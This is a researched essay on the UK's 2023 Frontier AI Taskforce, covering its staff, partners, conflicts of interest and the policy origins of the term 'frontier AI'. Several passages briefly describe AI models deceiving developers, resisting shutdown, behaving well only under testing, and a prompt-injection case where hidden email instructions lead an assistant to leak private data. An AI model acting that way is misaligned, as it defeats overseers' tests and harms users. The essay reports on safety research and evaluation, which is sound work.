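The UK government's April plan, set out in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, was for the Taskforce to spend its money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. Ministers also gave it a say in how to use about £900 million of new public computing power. Pieters (2023) wrote the next day, in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, that the main motive appeared to be economic growth. That is one reader's opinion, but he posted it on the EA Forum, where people would probably have noticed a victory for AI safety.

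The change began with Hogarth's appointment in June. The UK government made safety research "a key focus" for the months before the summit, while keeping the older aims of building British capability and using AI to improve the economy. Hogarth later said at a House of Lords inquiry that he had been told to report to the prime minister and the technology secretary and to "rapidly build out a research team" that could help them find the right guardrails (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

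Hogarth called the aim "state capacity" and compared AI with fertility treatment. He said Britain had been able to regulate test-tube babies because its universities and public bodies understood the technology. In AI, many of the best academics had left for companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies knew more than anyone in government. OpenAI had published a summary of its own safety tests when it released GPT-4. Hogarth thought this was an earnest effort, but he did not want the state to depend on companies "marking their own homework".

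The Taskforce wanted models to be evaluated by people who did not work for the developer. Its researchers would try to provoke harmful behavior from a model, a practice called red-teaming. They would also fine-tune models, or train them further on chosen material, to find out how far someone could extend a model's abilities in a field such as hacking.

The government announced the new name on 7 September. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave two examples of the "frontier" risks (those from the most capable general-purpose models) behind the change, both involving misuse. A system that approached human ability at writing software could make cyberattacks easier, and one that became better at modeling biology could add to biological threats. Loss of control was not among the reasons given for the new name, although one of the partners announced that day, ARC Evals,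 worked on a closely related problem.

Officially, the Taskforce never gave up its original purpose. In a written statement published by the UK Parliament, which also covered the renaming, the government still described the £100 million as money to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI". In a Lords answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister described the Taskforce's mission as both supporting the use of foundation models in the public and private sectors and evaluating the risks of the most advanced ones.

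In practice, the Taskforce put testing first. Ministers had promised pilots in public services within six months of the April announcement, or by late October. In its second progress report, published on 30 October, the Taskforce described researchers, partners, computing power and summit demonstrations, but no pilot in a hospital, school or government office. Other parts of government may have run pilots.

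Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had served on the AI Council, told the same Lords hearing that he had chaired a group to feed ideas for such pilots into the Taskforce. The group had looked at subjects such as government call centers. It had no defense proposal, he said, because people in that field were very hard to reach. He wondered why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence, since the American equivalent was a defense task force.

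Hogarth denied that the Taskforce had given up on the benefits of AI. He called it "a sequencing challenge" and said the government should deal with cyber and biological risks before turning to opportunities, because the consequences of being late could be large. He also told the peers that a start-up that tries to do everything at once tends to do nothing.

Hogarth wanted to move quickly mostly because computing power was growing so fast. He said that the computing resources available to a given model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade and could grow by a factor of up to another million in the next. Investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion over the past decade. As an investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, he didn't need the literature on existential risk to notice these trends,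 though he had used some of its language in his *Financial Times* essay.

### Who controlled the Taskforce

Hogarth liked to call the Taskforce "a start-up inside government". In June the government had said that the Taskforce would have delegated authority, like the Vaccine Taskforce, so that he could make decisions quickly. Its formal arrangements were more ordinary. The Taskforce said it was functionally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose senior civil servant answered for its spending. The Treasury applied its usual controls, and DSIT ministers answered to Parliament.

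The Taskforce had an unusually direct connection to Downing Street. Hogarth reported to Sunak, and the Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from running the prime minister's domestic private office. Clifford, who was helping Sunak prepare the summit, became vice-chair of the advisory board. No research center had a comparable position. This helps explain how Sunak's new concern could change the Taskforce within weeks, when the promises of 2021 had produced so little.

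The £100 million was a large sum for a new research team, though small compared with national science funding. Lawrence, who understood it to cover five years, compared it with a national research budget of roughly £7 billion a year. He was "a little nervous" about the attention it received. He had advised government for seven years and resented the suggestion that it had lacked expertise. He also pointed to publicly funded programs on trustworthy and responsible AI that had attracted far less notice.

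By September, Hogarth had spent the Taskforce's money mainly on recruitment. When he arrived, DSIT had one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later there were ten, and Hogarth complained that private employers were offering such people ten times as much to stay. The Taskforce measured its progress in years of combined experience, which rose from three in June to 50 in September and 150 by the end of October. This is a convenient way to track recruitment but a poor way to judge the work, since it leaves out what the researchers had found.

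### What the companies had promised

Testing depended on access to models that belonged to private companies. In June, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to "early or priority access". On 7 September, Hogarth wrote that they had committed to "deep model access". In its second progress report, published two days before the summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that it had been working with the companies since June "to secure this world first model access". This suggests that the government was still turning the promise into usable access.

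After the companies refused to hand over their models' weights, British testers had to use models running on the companies' own computers. If a company's employees could watch the tests, they might learn what the government was looking for and adjust a model to conceal unsafe behavior. The testers also could not enter state secrets into a company's computers.

According to TIME, the two sides then compromised. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the government agreed not to enter classified information. Testers would ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, on the reasoning that a model able to give detailed advice on designing experiments with one could do the same with the other. TIME doesn't say when the two sides agreed to this, and the tests it reports took place after the Taskforce had become the AI Safety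 Institute.

The arrangement made the government less reliant on the companies' own findings, but the government still needed their cooperation, which no law required. According to TIME, officials concluded that it was far more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to antagonize them and risk losing access.

The Taskforce also needed computing power for its experiments. It worked with Downing Street's data science team and helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer. The April plan had included public computing power to help Britain compete, but by October the Taskforce was presenting it mainly as a way to do more safety research.

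### Advisers and staff

The table covers the seven people on the first advisory board, the main staff the Taskforce named before the summit, and one secondee. Its last column distinguishes a job at one of the centers from weaker links, such as a shared donor.

| Person | Role in 2023 | Employer or background | Tie to the centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Board member | Université de Montréal; founder of the Mila AI institute | None shown |
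| Paul Christiano | Board member | Alignment Research Center; formerly OpenAI | Same donor: Open Philanthropy funded his organization |
| Matt Collins | Board member | Deputy National Security Adviser | None shown |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Board member | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | None shown |
| Alex van Someren | Board member | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security; former investor | None shown |
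| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Board member | Family doctor; chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | None shown |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the board | Entrepreneur First, an investment firm; chair of the state research agency ARIA | Indirect: a relative at GovAI, on record by 2025 |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Associate professor, Oxford | None shown; university only |
| David Krueger | Helped to plan the research before the summit | Assistant professor, Cambridge | None shown; university only |
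| Nitarshan Rajkumar | DSIT's first frontier AI researcher | On leave from a PhD | None shown |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | Civil servant from Downing Street | None shown |
| Jess Whittlestone | Secondee | CLTR | Formerly at CSER |
| Jade Leung | Joined in October | Formerly OpenAI | Formerly in FHI's governance program |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Adviser on social harms, from October | Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems | None shown |

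Nobody in the table held a job at one of the centers when they joined the Taskforce's work. Two had worked at one earlier, one shared a donor with the centers, and one had a family connection that may not have existed in 2023. The published descriptions of the other ten show no tie, but these are short official biographies that leave out grants, visits and joint papers. Open Philanthropy has funded machine-learning research at several universities, so the academics in particular may have had links missing from the table.

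The board was weighted toward national security. Going by the published descriptions, three of its seven members came from that field (Collins, Keast-Butler and van Someren) and two from AI research (Bengio and Christiano). The other two were a doctor and an investor who worked for the prime minister. According to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*, the government added "IYKYK" ("if you know you know") after Collins's title.

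That balance suits a body worried about hackers and biological weapons rather than an existential-risk institute. Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had spent his career in the wider network and at OpenAI, came closest to the sort of adviser such an institute would have. Hogarth told the Lords that he wanted to connect people who understood AI with officials who had spent their careers preventing cyber and biological attacks. Until then, the companies had been working out the national security implications of their software by themselves.

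Dido Harding, a Conservative peer, objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She reminded Hogarth that Mary Warnock, who had led the fertility inquiry, was a philosopher, not a biologist. She thought he was building a team from a single discipline and could not see how AI researchers alone would produce good guardrails.

Hogarth asked for patience because he was only 11 weeks into the job, and promised more members. He said Stokes-Lampard could speak for patients who had diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. He also argued that national security affects ordinary life, citing the WannaCry cyberattack on the National Health Service, which cost £90 million and disrupted more than 80 hospital trusts. Stokes-Lampard's experience was relevant, but it did not really address the question about ethicists. The October recruitment of Chowdhury, who had led a team on ethics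 and accountability in machine learning at Twitter, came closer.

### Oxford and Cambridge posts

Yarin Gal, appointed research director in September, led the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group and kept his university post. His group was not part of FHI, which belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He brought the Taskforce technical knowledge of machine learning, and his Oxford post is not evidence of his views on human extinction.

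David Krueger, who led a research group on deep learning and alignment at Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning lab, is harder to classify because of his subject. Alignment had been a concern at FHI for years, and someone who works on it is likely to know the people and arguments of the existential-risk field. But the Taskforce introduced him as a member of his lab, without mentioning CSER, and gave him the limited job of helping to scope the research program before the summit. Computer Weekly called the role consultative.

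Lawrence and Krueger both worked at Cambridge but approached AI very differently, so a Cambridge affiliation is a poor guide to a researcher's views. Lawrence, a professor of machine learning in a post named after DeepMind, disliked the term "artificial intelligence", doubted the emphasis on a small central team and wanted more attention to how technology and society interact.

The link through Whittlestone and Leung is much stronger. Both wrote the AI chapter of *Future Proof* in 2021 with Markus Anderljung, who later went on loan to the Cabinet Office. By the time of the summit, all three had worked inside the British government.

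Leung finished her Oxford doctoral thesis on AI governance in 2019, and the Frontier AI Taskforce recommended it in its second progress report. This is a rare case of the Taskforce directing the public to work from the circle around FHI. The papers the Taskforce listed from its own team and partners instead covered how AI systems can search for improvements, a failure of language models to generalize, and rules for AI behavior drawn from public opinion.

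Leung and Whittlestone can explain at most part of the Taskforce's turn to frontier AI safety. The Taskforce announced Leung's arrival on 30 October, more than seven weeks after it had taken its new name and published its priorities. She could influence its later work, but it had already chosen to focus on testing. Whittlestone was in government earlier, but on secondment from a think tank and without a seat on the board. Neither had the authority of Hogarth, Clifford or Ilott.

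Rajkumar may have mattered more in the first months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, recruited him in April, before Hogarth's appointment, and Hogarth wrote that he had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety. Hogarth wrote in the progress report that Rajkumar had paused his PhD, but told the Lords that he had dropped out of it. Hogarth did not connect him with a risk center in either account.

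The rest of the technical team came from a small set of employers. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth named Microsoft, DeepMind and three American groups concerned with the safety of advanced AI: the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The list, which covers only part of the staff, does not include FHI, CSER or GovAI.

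### Partners and funders

Hogarth announced six main partners on 7 September. They resemble the staff more than the board, with a large share from the wider network.

| Partner | Type of organization | Work for the Taskforce | Tie to the centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Non-profit, part of the Alignment Research Center | Assessing risks just beyond the current frontier | Same donor |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit that studies AI safety | Contributing to the same agenda | Same donor |
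| RAND | American policy research institute | Contributing to the same agenda | Same donor |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit for research and advocacy | Connecting the Taskforce with other scientists | Same donor |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity company | Studying how AI affects cybersecurity | None shown |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Non-profit that designs ways to govern technology | Developing tests of social effects | None shown |

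None of the six partners was one of the centers. Four had received grants from Open Philanthropy, which also funded FHI and GovAI. Politico made this funding a public issue on 14 September, a week after the announcement.

The recipients depended on grants to different degrees. RAND was founded in the 1940s and does much of its work for the American government, so one foundation's money did not define it. Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety were young organizations whose survival depended much more on donors who cared about advanced AI. Treating all four as branches of effective altruism would overstate RAND's tie to the movement and probably understate the smaller groups' ties.

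The common donor also has an innocent explanation. In 2023 few organizations outside the AI companies knew how to test models for dangerous capabilities. ARC Evals had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to copy themselves, acquire resources and cope with obstacles without human help. A government that wanted such tests within weeks would have had trouble avoiding Open Philanthropy's grantees.

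The foundation still had influence, because philanthropy had helped to decide which skills existed. If donors had spent the same money on people who test AI for discrimination in hiring, ministers in a hurry would have found a different set of experts ready to start. Open Philanthropy's earlier choices would have mattered even if it had lobbied no one in Downing Street. This influence came through the wider network and would have worked in much the same way if CSER had never existed.

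The Taskforce's partners became more commercial and more varied over the next seven weeks. By 30 October there were 11, including the British AI companies Advai and Faculty, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for sharing access to data and models. The eleventh, Apollo Research, worked with the Taskforce to understand the risk of losing control of AI. Apollo looked for deceptive alignment, where a model appears to follow its developers' wishes while pursuing other aims.

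ARC Evals and Apollo brought loss of control, which the renaming had left out, into the Taskforce's work. By the end of October, the Taskforce was preparing summit demonstrations on loss of control, misuse, harm to society and unpredictable progress. Oxford philosophers had written about loss of control long before, but the people working on it for the government were mostly specialists who ran experiments on language models.

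Not all of the Taskforce's partnerships were about catastrophe. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society. Trail of Bits put its work under a specialist who had led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Critics could fairly ask how much weight the social tests would have beside the security work, but Hogarth had included the social tests from the first announcement.

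The Taskforce also received informal help, which is harder to trace. After a trip to the San Francisco area, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been telling people to join the Taskforce and had used their goodwill with company leaders to promote it. He addressed them as an "emerging international network" of people who took the technology seriously. He did not name them, but some probably belonged to the wider network and others to the companies, and many may have moved between the two.

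### Conflicts of interest

Hogarth's investments were the most obvious problem. Tech Monitor reported in June that he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups through his venture capital firm, Plural. He was going to examine an industry in which he had a large financial stake and choose organizations from it to work with. The government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe.

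Investments in companies that sell protection against AI deserve as much attention as investments in companies that build it, because those investors could gain from ministers' alarm, while investors in AI builders might want ministers to stay calm. DSIT's department head therefore had to consider both kinds of interest.

Hogarth told the Lords that he had gone through every investment with her and that selling had been "reasonably expensive". He saw "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and giving up valuable shares to do it. Tina Stowell, the committee's chair, accepted that anyone with the right experience would have conflicts, but she wanted the details published, to protect him as much as anyone else. Hogarth welcomed the idea and suggested that the department was waiting to publish them until the sales were complete.

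She wrote to DSIT on 22 September. In her reply of 19 October, Munby (2023), the department's permanent secretary, said that she had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings in detail and had signed a joint statement with him on how to deal with them. Munby refused to publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive, so Parliament had to rely on her account. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" the measures, which were therefore still unfinished four months after his appointment and less than two weeks before the summit.

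Details that DSIT later released mostly support her. The February 2025 version of DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four holdings within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three, and the department fixed the share price as of June 2023 so that he would not profit from anything that happened after he became chair. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI holding. He also had to stay out of purchasing decisions where he had a financial interest, and he could not share confidential information with his outside businesses.

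He remained a partner at Plural, but agreed not to take part in its decisions about companies directly within the Taskforce's scope. These are reasonable safeguards against personal profit, though they do less to address the outlook someone acquires over years of investing in an industry.

Hogarth's testimony at the hearing is some evidence that he was not trying to help Stability AI, in which he had invested. Another witness, Ben Brooks, who represented the company, welcomed Hogarth's appointment and argued for more public support for open models, which developers can download and adapt. Hogarth praised some of Stability AI's work but told the peers that companies released open models for business reasons and that doing so was "not altruistic". He also warned that nobody could recall an open model once it had spread.

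Faculty's links to the Taskforce have received less attention. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, praised the original £100 million in the government's announcement, and by October the company was a Taskforce partner. Hogarth had owned shares in Faculty. He sold them even though DSIT judged the company to be outside the Taskforce's scope, a surprising judgement about a company that became its partner.

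Clifford had a stake in Faculty too. The DSIT document *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* sets out the terms of a government job he began in January 2025, including a promise to try to sell the shares. He must therefore still have owned them then, but DSIT does not say when he bought them. He was also an investor in Plural Platform, which appears to be a fund of Hogarth's firm. None of this proves that either man steered money to Faculty, and the usual rules on recusal may have dealt with any conflict of interest. But these financial ties are closer than any that the published documents show between the Taskforce's leaders and the centers.

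The same document, a register from February 2025, records that a member of Clifford's family was a research scholar at GovAI and had recently been on secondment to DSIT. Given the register's date, the connection may not go back to 2023, so it is only a weak tie to the centers.

Christiano's position was awkward in another way, because he sat on the Taskforce's advisory board while ARC Evals, part of the organization he had co-founded, was one of the Taskforce's partners. ARC Evals had also worked with OpenAI, his former employer. The Taskforce said that DSIT's normal conflicts policy applied to all appointments, but did not explain how it handled this overlap. In such a small field, it would have been difficult to find an adviser of his standing with no such connection.

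Luke Kemp of CSER objected more broadly to existential-risk staff moving into policymaking and to regulators having close ties to AI companies. The known secondments give limited support to his first objection. Whittlestone's move from CLTR and Anderljung's earlier loan to the Cabinet Office fit it, but Siddarth and Huang came from an organization with a different purpose, and most of the technical staff came from companies and American research groups.

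His case was stronger on company ties. Leung went from OpenAI to the body that would test OpenAI's models, Christiano had led a team at OpenAI, and Hogarth was recruiting from DeepMind and Microsoft. Hogarth argued that the state could not judge the companies without hiring people who knew how their systems worked. He had quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said in May that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". The Taskforce could examine a model but had no legal power to stop its release, so in 2023 nobody on its staff was regulating a former employer.

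Concern about company ties resurfaced after the Taskforce, when Clifford accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, which invests public money in research, much of it on AI. The House of Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest", and he then resigned from ARIA. In UK Parliament's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, the committee still wanted to know why the government had reportedly first decided to let him hold both posts.

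## How the term "frontier AI" passed from research papers into government

"Frontier" was a new word in government when the Taskforce put it in its name in September 2023. Ministers had talked about foundation models through the spring and were still doing so when they appointed Hogarth on 18 June. Sunak had used "frontier" on 12 June, but only for companies, when he called Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic "the frontier labs" in the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023).

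AI developers were already using the word by then, so it can't be traced to a single document. But two papers published in May and July 2023 defined it and attached policies to it. People from GovAI, CSER and CLTR worked on both, alongside staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### The May paper: testing for extreme risks

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued that developers, who already tested general-purpose models for bias and toxic language, should also test them for the ability to cause disasters. They counted a risk as extreme if it could cause tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption on the scale of a war between states.

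Thirteen of the 21 authors worked for AI companies, ten of them at Google DeepMind. Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung were at GovAI, Shahar Avin was at Cambridge's CSER, and Jess Whittlestone was at CLTR. None listed FHI as an employer, although two of the company authors, Allan Dafoe and Jade Leung, had come from its governance program. Leung had also helped organize a workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities in February 2023, before GPT-4 and the white paper came out.

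The paper recommended that developers assess whether each model could cause extreme harm and whether it would use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, political strategy, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. It also recommended that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, on the assumption that someone might misuse it or that its goals might be wrong.

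Before training a large model, a developer would study smaller ones for early warnings. It would then test the large model at intervals during training, and delay or pause if the results were bad enough. Outside researchers and auditors would examine the model before release, and testing would continue afterwards because users find abilities that developers miss. Shevlane and colleagues asked policymakers to track dangerous capabilities, fund outside testers and require external audits of highly capable models.

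They also described how the tests could fail. A model that recognized it was being tested might behave well only during the test. A developer might train a model to pass the tests, a risk they compared to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

They defined the frontier loosely. A frontier model was close to or better than the most capable existing models and differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They reasoned that more capable models could do more harm and that researchers understood unfamiliar models less well.

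The choice of method also narrowed the list of risks. In *Future Proof* in 2021, Whittlestone, Anderljung and Leung had listed accidents and structural risks alongside misuse. In May 2023 the same three and their co-authors set structural risks aside, since testing a model reveals little about harms that depend mostly on the society around it. They also left out harm from incompetent models. That left misuse and misalignment, which are very close to the pair the government later chose for the summit, misuse and loss of control.

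By the end of October, five of the paper's 21 authors (Bengio, Christiano, Leung, Siddarth and Whittlestone) were working for or advising the Taskforce or its department. The Taskforce's program of testing models for dangerous capabilities is therefore the clearest case of a proposal entering government along with some of the people who made it, though most of the 21 came from companies.

### The July paper: standards, registration and licenses

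Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, turned from testing to law. Seven of the 24 authors had also co-written the May paper. Four listed GovAI as an affiliation, Avin listed CSER, and eight listed an AI company or its research arm, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The group cautioned that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer.

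*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* defined frontier AI by the harm it might do. A frontier model was a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. It might, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon or evade human control through deception. The definition used "could" so that rules would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. According to the paper, existing models did not yet appear to have such abilities, but regulators should assume the next generation might.

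They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would not be enough.

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi. Others appear after release, as when users found that a model solved problems better if they asked it to reason step by step.
- **Unsafe deployment.** Users keep finding ways around safeguards. Someone could hide instructions in an email, for instance, and an AI assistant that read it might send them the owner's private data.
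- **Proliferation.** In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. Within a week, people had posted the full model on several websites.

Rules for particular uses will miss some of the worst cases if nobody knows what a model can do or who will end up with it. This was an argument against relying on the British white paper's approach, which left regulation to each sector. Anderljung and colleagues cited the white paper and its focus on context, but wrote mainly with the United States in mind. They named Britain and the United States as natural leaders.

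The paper proposed three building blocks. Governments would support a process for writing safety standards, with AI researchers, ethics experts and consumer representatives taking part. Developers would register and report on their most advanced work so that regulators could anticipate new developments. An authority would enforce the standards with fines and possibly licenses.

A license to release a model would work like approval for a new drug. A license to develop one would be more unusual, but "Frontier AI Regulation" cited American rules on experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens, where the research itself can do harm. Thieves could also steal a model before its release. The paper said that licenses were justified only for the riskiest work and that requiring them for existing systems could be excessive.

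Their draft standards would base the conditions for releasing a model on its test results. A chatbot that could answer school biology questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that could help design vaccines, but also predict which pathogens would escape them, would need strong safeguards and checks on who was using it. If a model could design a pathogen capable of causing a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture, the developer should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

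### The presentation at No. 10

Politico reported on 14 September that the July paper had reached Downing Street. According to a CLTR memo, CLTR presented it at No. 10 to the prime minister's special advisers on AI, with the director and deputy director of DSIT also there. These two ranks are below the head of a British department, so they were probably the officials responsible for AI policy. Politico gave no date for the meeting, but it cited an August update from CLTR for a related story, so the meeting probably took place before the Taskforce changed its name.

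The memo is CLTR's own account and does not record what the advisers thought, so it is better evidence that CLTR had access to them than that it influenced them. It also shows how the centers and the wider network divided the work. GovAI's Anderljung was the paper's first author, but CLTR, a think tank set up to advise government, took the paper to No. 10.

In August Whittlestone, one of the paper's six main contributors, was informally advising several policy teams at DSIT while she waited to start a one-day-a-week secondment. Officials could have learned the definition from her, from the presentation or from the paper itself, which was widely discussed.

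The government adopted the vocabulary of the two papers and the voluntary testing that both recommended as a start, but not their main proposals. Ministers created no licenses and no compulsory register.

### Three definitions

On the day the Taskforce took its new name, UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* included a definition of frontier AI almost identical to the July paper's, with "severely threaten" in place of "pose severe risks to". Ministers repeated the phrase "public safety and global security" when they explained the new name to the UK Parliament. This matching wording is stronger evidence of borrowing than the resemblances in the 2021 strategy.

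The UK government then used a different definition for the summit and set it out in its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The table applies each definition to the same cases.

| | July paper | Taskforce, September | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Foundation models | Foundation models | General-purpose models, most often foundation models |
| Test | "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety and global security" | "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |
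| The best models of 2023 | Apparently not dangerous enough, though their successors might be | Depends on a judgment of danger | Included |
| A leading model known to be harmless | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| A dangerous model that newer ones have overtaken | Included | Included | Excluded |
| A dangerous system built for one task | Excluded | Excluded | Outside the definition, but within the summit's scope |

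The first two definitions depend on how dangerous a model is, and the third on how advanced it is compared with other models. A definition based on danger fits the purpose of regulation, but someone has to judge a model's danger before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. Anderljung and colleagues listed this as a drawback, and some of them would have preferred to define the frontier by new and broad capabilities. The summit's definition avoided the problem. Governments that disagreed about whether AI could cause a catastrophe could still agree on which models were the most advanced, which probably made it easier to hold a meeting.

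The most advanced models are not always the most dangerous. In criminals' hands, last year's best model can do as much damage as it could last year, yet under the summit's definition it is no longer frontier AI once better models arrive. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that AI governance should not cover those models alone.

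Officials wrote that they chose the summit's subject because they understood the most dangerous capabilities to be at the frontier, and in some cases in narrow systems, which perform a specific task. Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow systems to be covered by other rules. One of their examples was a drug-discovery system that identified over 40,000 candidates when researchers used it to look for toxic molecules.

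### The companies' definition

The summit's wording is closer to an industry definition than to either research paper. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards. The announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined frontier models as large-scale models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and are more capable than the most advanced existing ones. The quoted phrase appears word for word in the summit's definition, and most of the rest is very similar.

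The UK government acknowledged that it had built on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors" but did not name them. The July paper was probably one source, but it had avoided the term "general-purpose AI" so that readers would not confuse its category with the one in the European Union's AI law. The summit's definition uses "general-purpose" and drops the reference to danger, so the companies are the more likely source of its wording. The government and the companies could also have drawn on an earlier text or on conversations with each other.

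Officials made one important change to the companies' definition, adding "match or" before "exceed". Read literally, the companies' version excludes every existing model, since a new model becomes one of the most advanced existing models as soon as it is finished. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reported the definition as covering models still in development. The government's version included GPT-4 and its rivals, and its wording resembled the May paper's "close to, or exceeding".

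By 25 October, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) described this as "the government's chosen definition". The Taskforce's definition, based on the July paper, had been the government's most prominent one for less than two months.

This makes it harder to credit the centers with the third of the four outcomes, the decision to focus on frontier models. Researchers at GovAI and CLTR helped supply the argument for treating the most capable models separately and the definition that came with the Taskforce's new name. But the definition that governments discussed at Bletchley seems to have come more from the companies. The two groups are also hard to separate, because company employees helped write both papers.

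### The objection that the term favors large companies

Mhairi Aitken, who researches AI ethics at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, objected to the term in the same Politico article. She argued that talk of frontier models was a way of suggesting that "you need to have Big Tech in the room", since only those companies were building them. The article added that the term shifted regulators' attention to the future and away from the risks of models already in use. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, an AI safety company, saw the close ties between effective altruists and AI companies as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

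The Frontier Model Forum made the suspicion easier to believe. Its members had to develop and deploy frontier models, so the companies in the category had also defined it. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the Forum possibly "the first true A.I. lobby".

Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licenses, and that regulators who relied on industry expertise could come to favor industry. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, powers to stop dominant companies from abusing their position, and waiting periods before regulators could take jobs in the industry. They also asked for detailed input from academics and civil society before any government put the proposals into practice.

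They answered the criticism that they were looking too far ahead by saying that governments should deal urgently with the risks of current AI, and that rules for frontier models would add to that work. In Britain, though, that work consisted of the white paper's approach, which was not backed by new legislation.

Answering both objections at once is difficult. The paper suggested that regulators might start by exempting any model trained with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 100 trillion trillion. That would spare small companies, because few could afford so much computing power. But by the paper's own estimate, perhaps no model had yet reached that threshold, so it would also have spared large companies' existing products. A lower threshold would have covered models already in use, but it would also have brought in more small developers.

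The paper described open models as valuable but suggested that it might be wise to hold back the most dangerous ones until developers could show that release was safe. Such a rule would restrict a company like Stability AI, which promoted open models, more than OpenAI, which sold access to GPT-4 without releasing the model.

GPT-4 clearly qualified as frontier AI under the definition used at the Bletchley summit, so the complaint about ignoring current models is weaker there, at least as far as the definition goes. Aitken's complaint is stronger, because a definition based on rank singles out the leading companies whether or not their models are dangerous. Under a definition based on danger, a small company or an open model could also qualify.

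Whittlestone told Politico that she shared the concern about companies dominating discussions of regulation and had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit. Michael Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that many of the foundation's grantees supported strong regulation over industry's objections. His reply fairly answers the claim that the grantees were simply working for the companies, but the regulation they supported could still be easier for large companies to afford than for small ones.

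After the summit, an article in Lawfare defended targeted rules for frontier models by pointing to a growing international consensus. It cited voluntary commitments that seven companies had made at the White House in July 2023, the declaration by 28 governments at Bletchley, and a special category for some foundation models in the EU's AI law, the only one of the three on its way to becoming binding.

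## The government's October 2023 papers and the research they cited

On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the government published a discussion paper and two annexes as evidence for the meeting. A guide to safety practices at AI companies followed on 27 October. Officials did not name the writers, but they published long lists of sources and advisers for the two biggest papers. Those lists are the best public way to check how much the government's argument drew on the centers' research.

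### The discussion paper

The UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, described what the newest models could do, then how fast they were likely to improve, and then the dangers. The summit's scope covered misuse and loss of control. *Frontier AI* added a third category, societal harms, and placed it first. This category included damage to public information, lost jobs, and bias. The paper also described conditions that could make every danger worse: there were no agreed safety standards, nobody could explain how the models worked inside, and competing companies had weak incentives to spend on safety.

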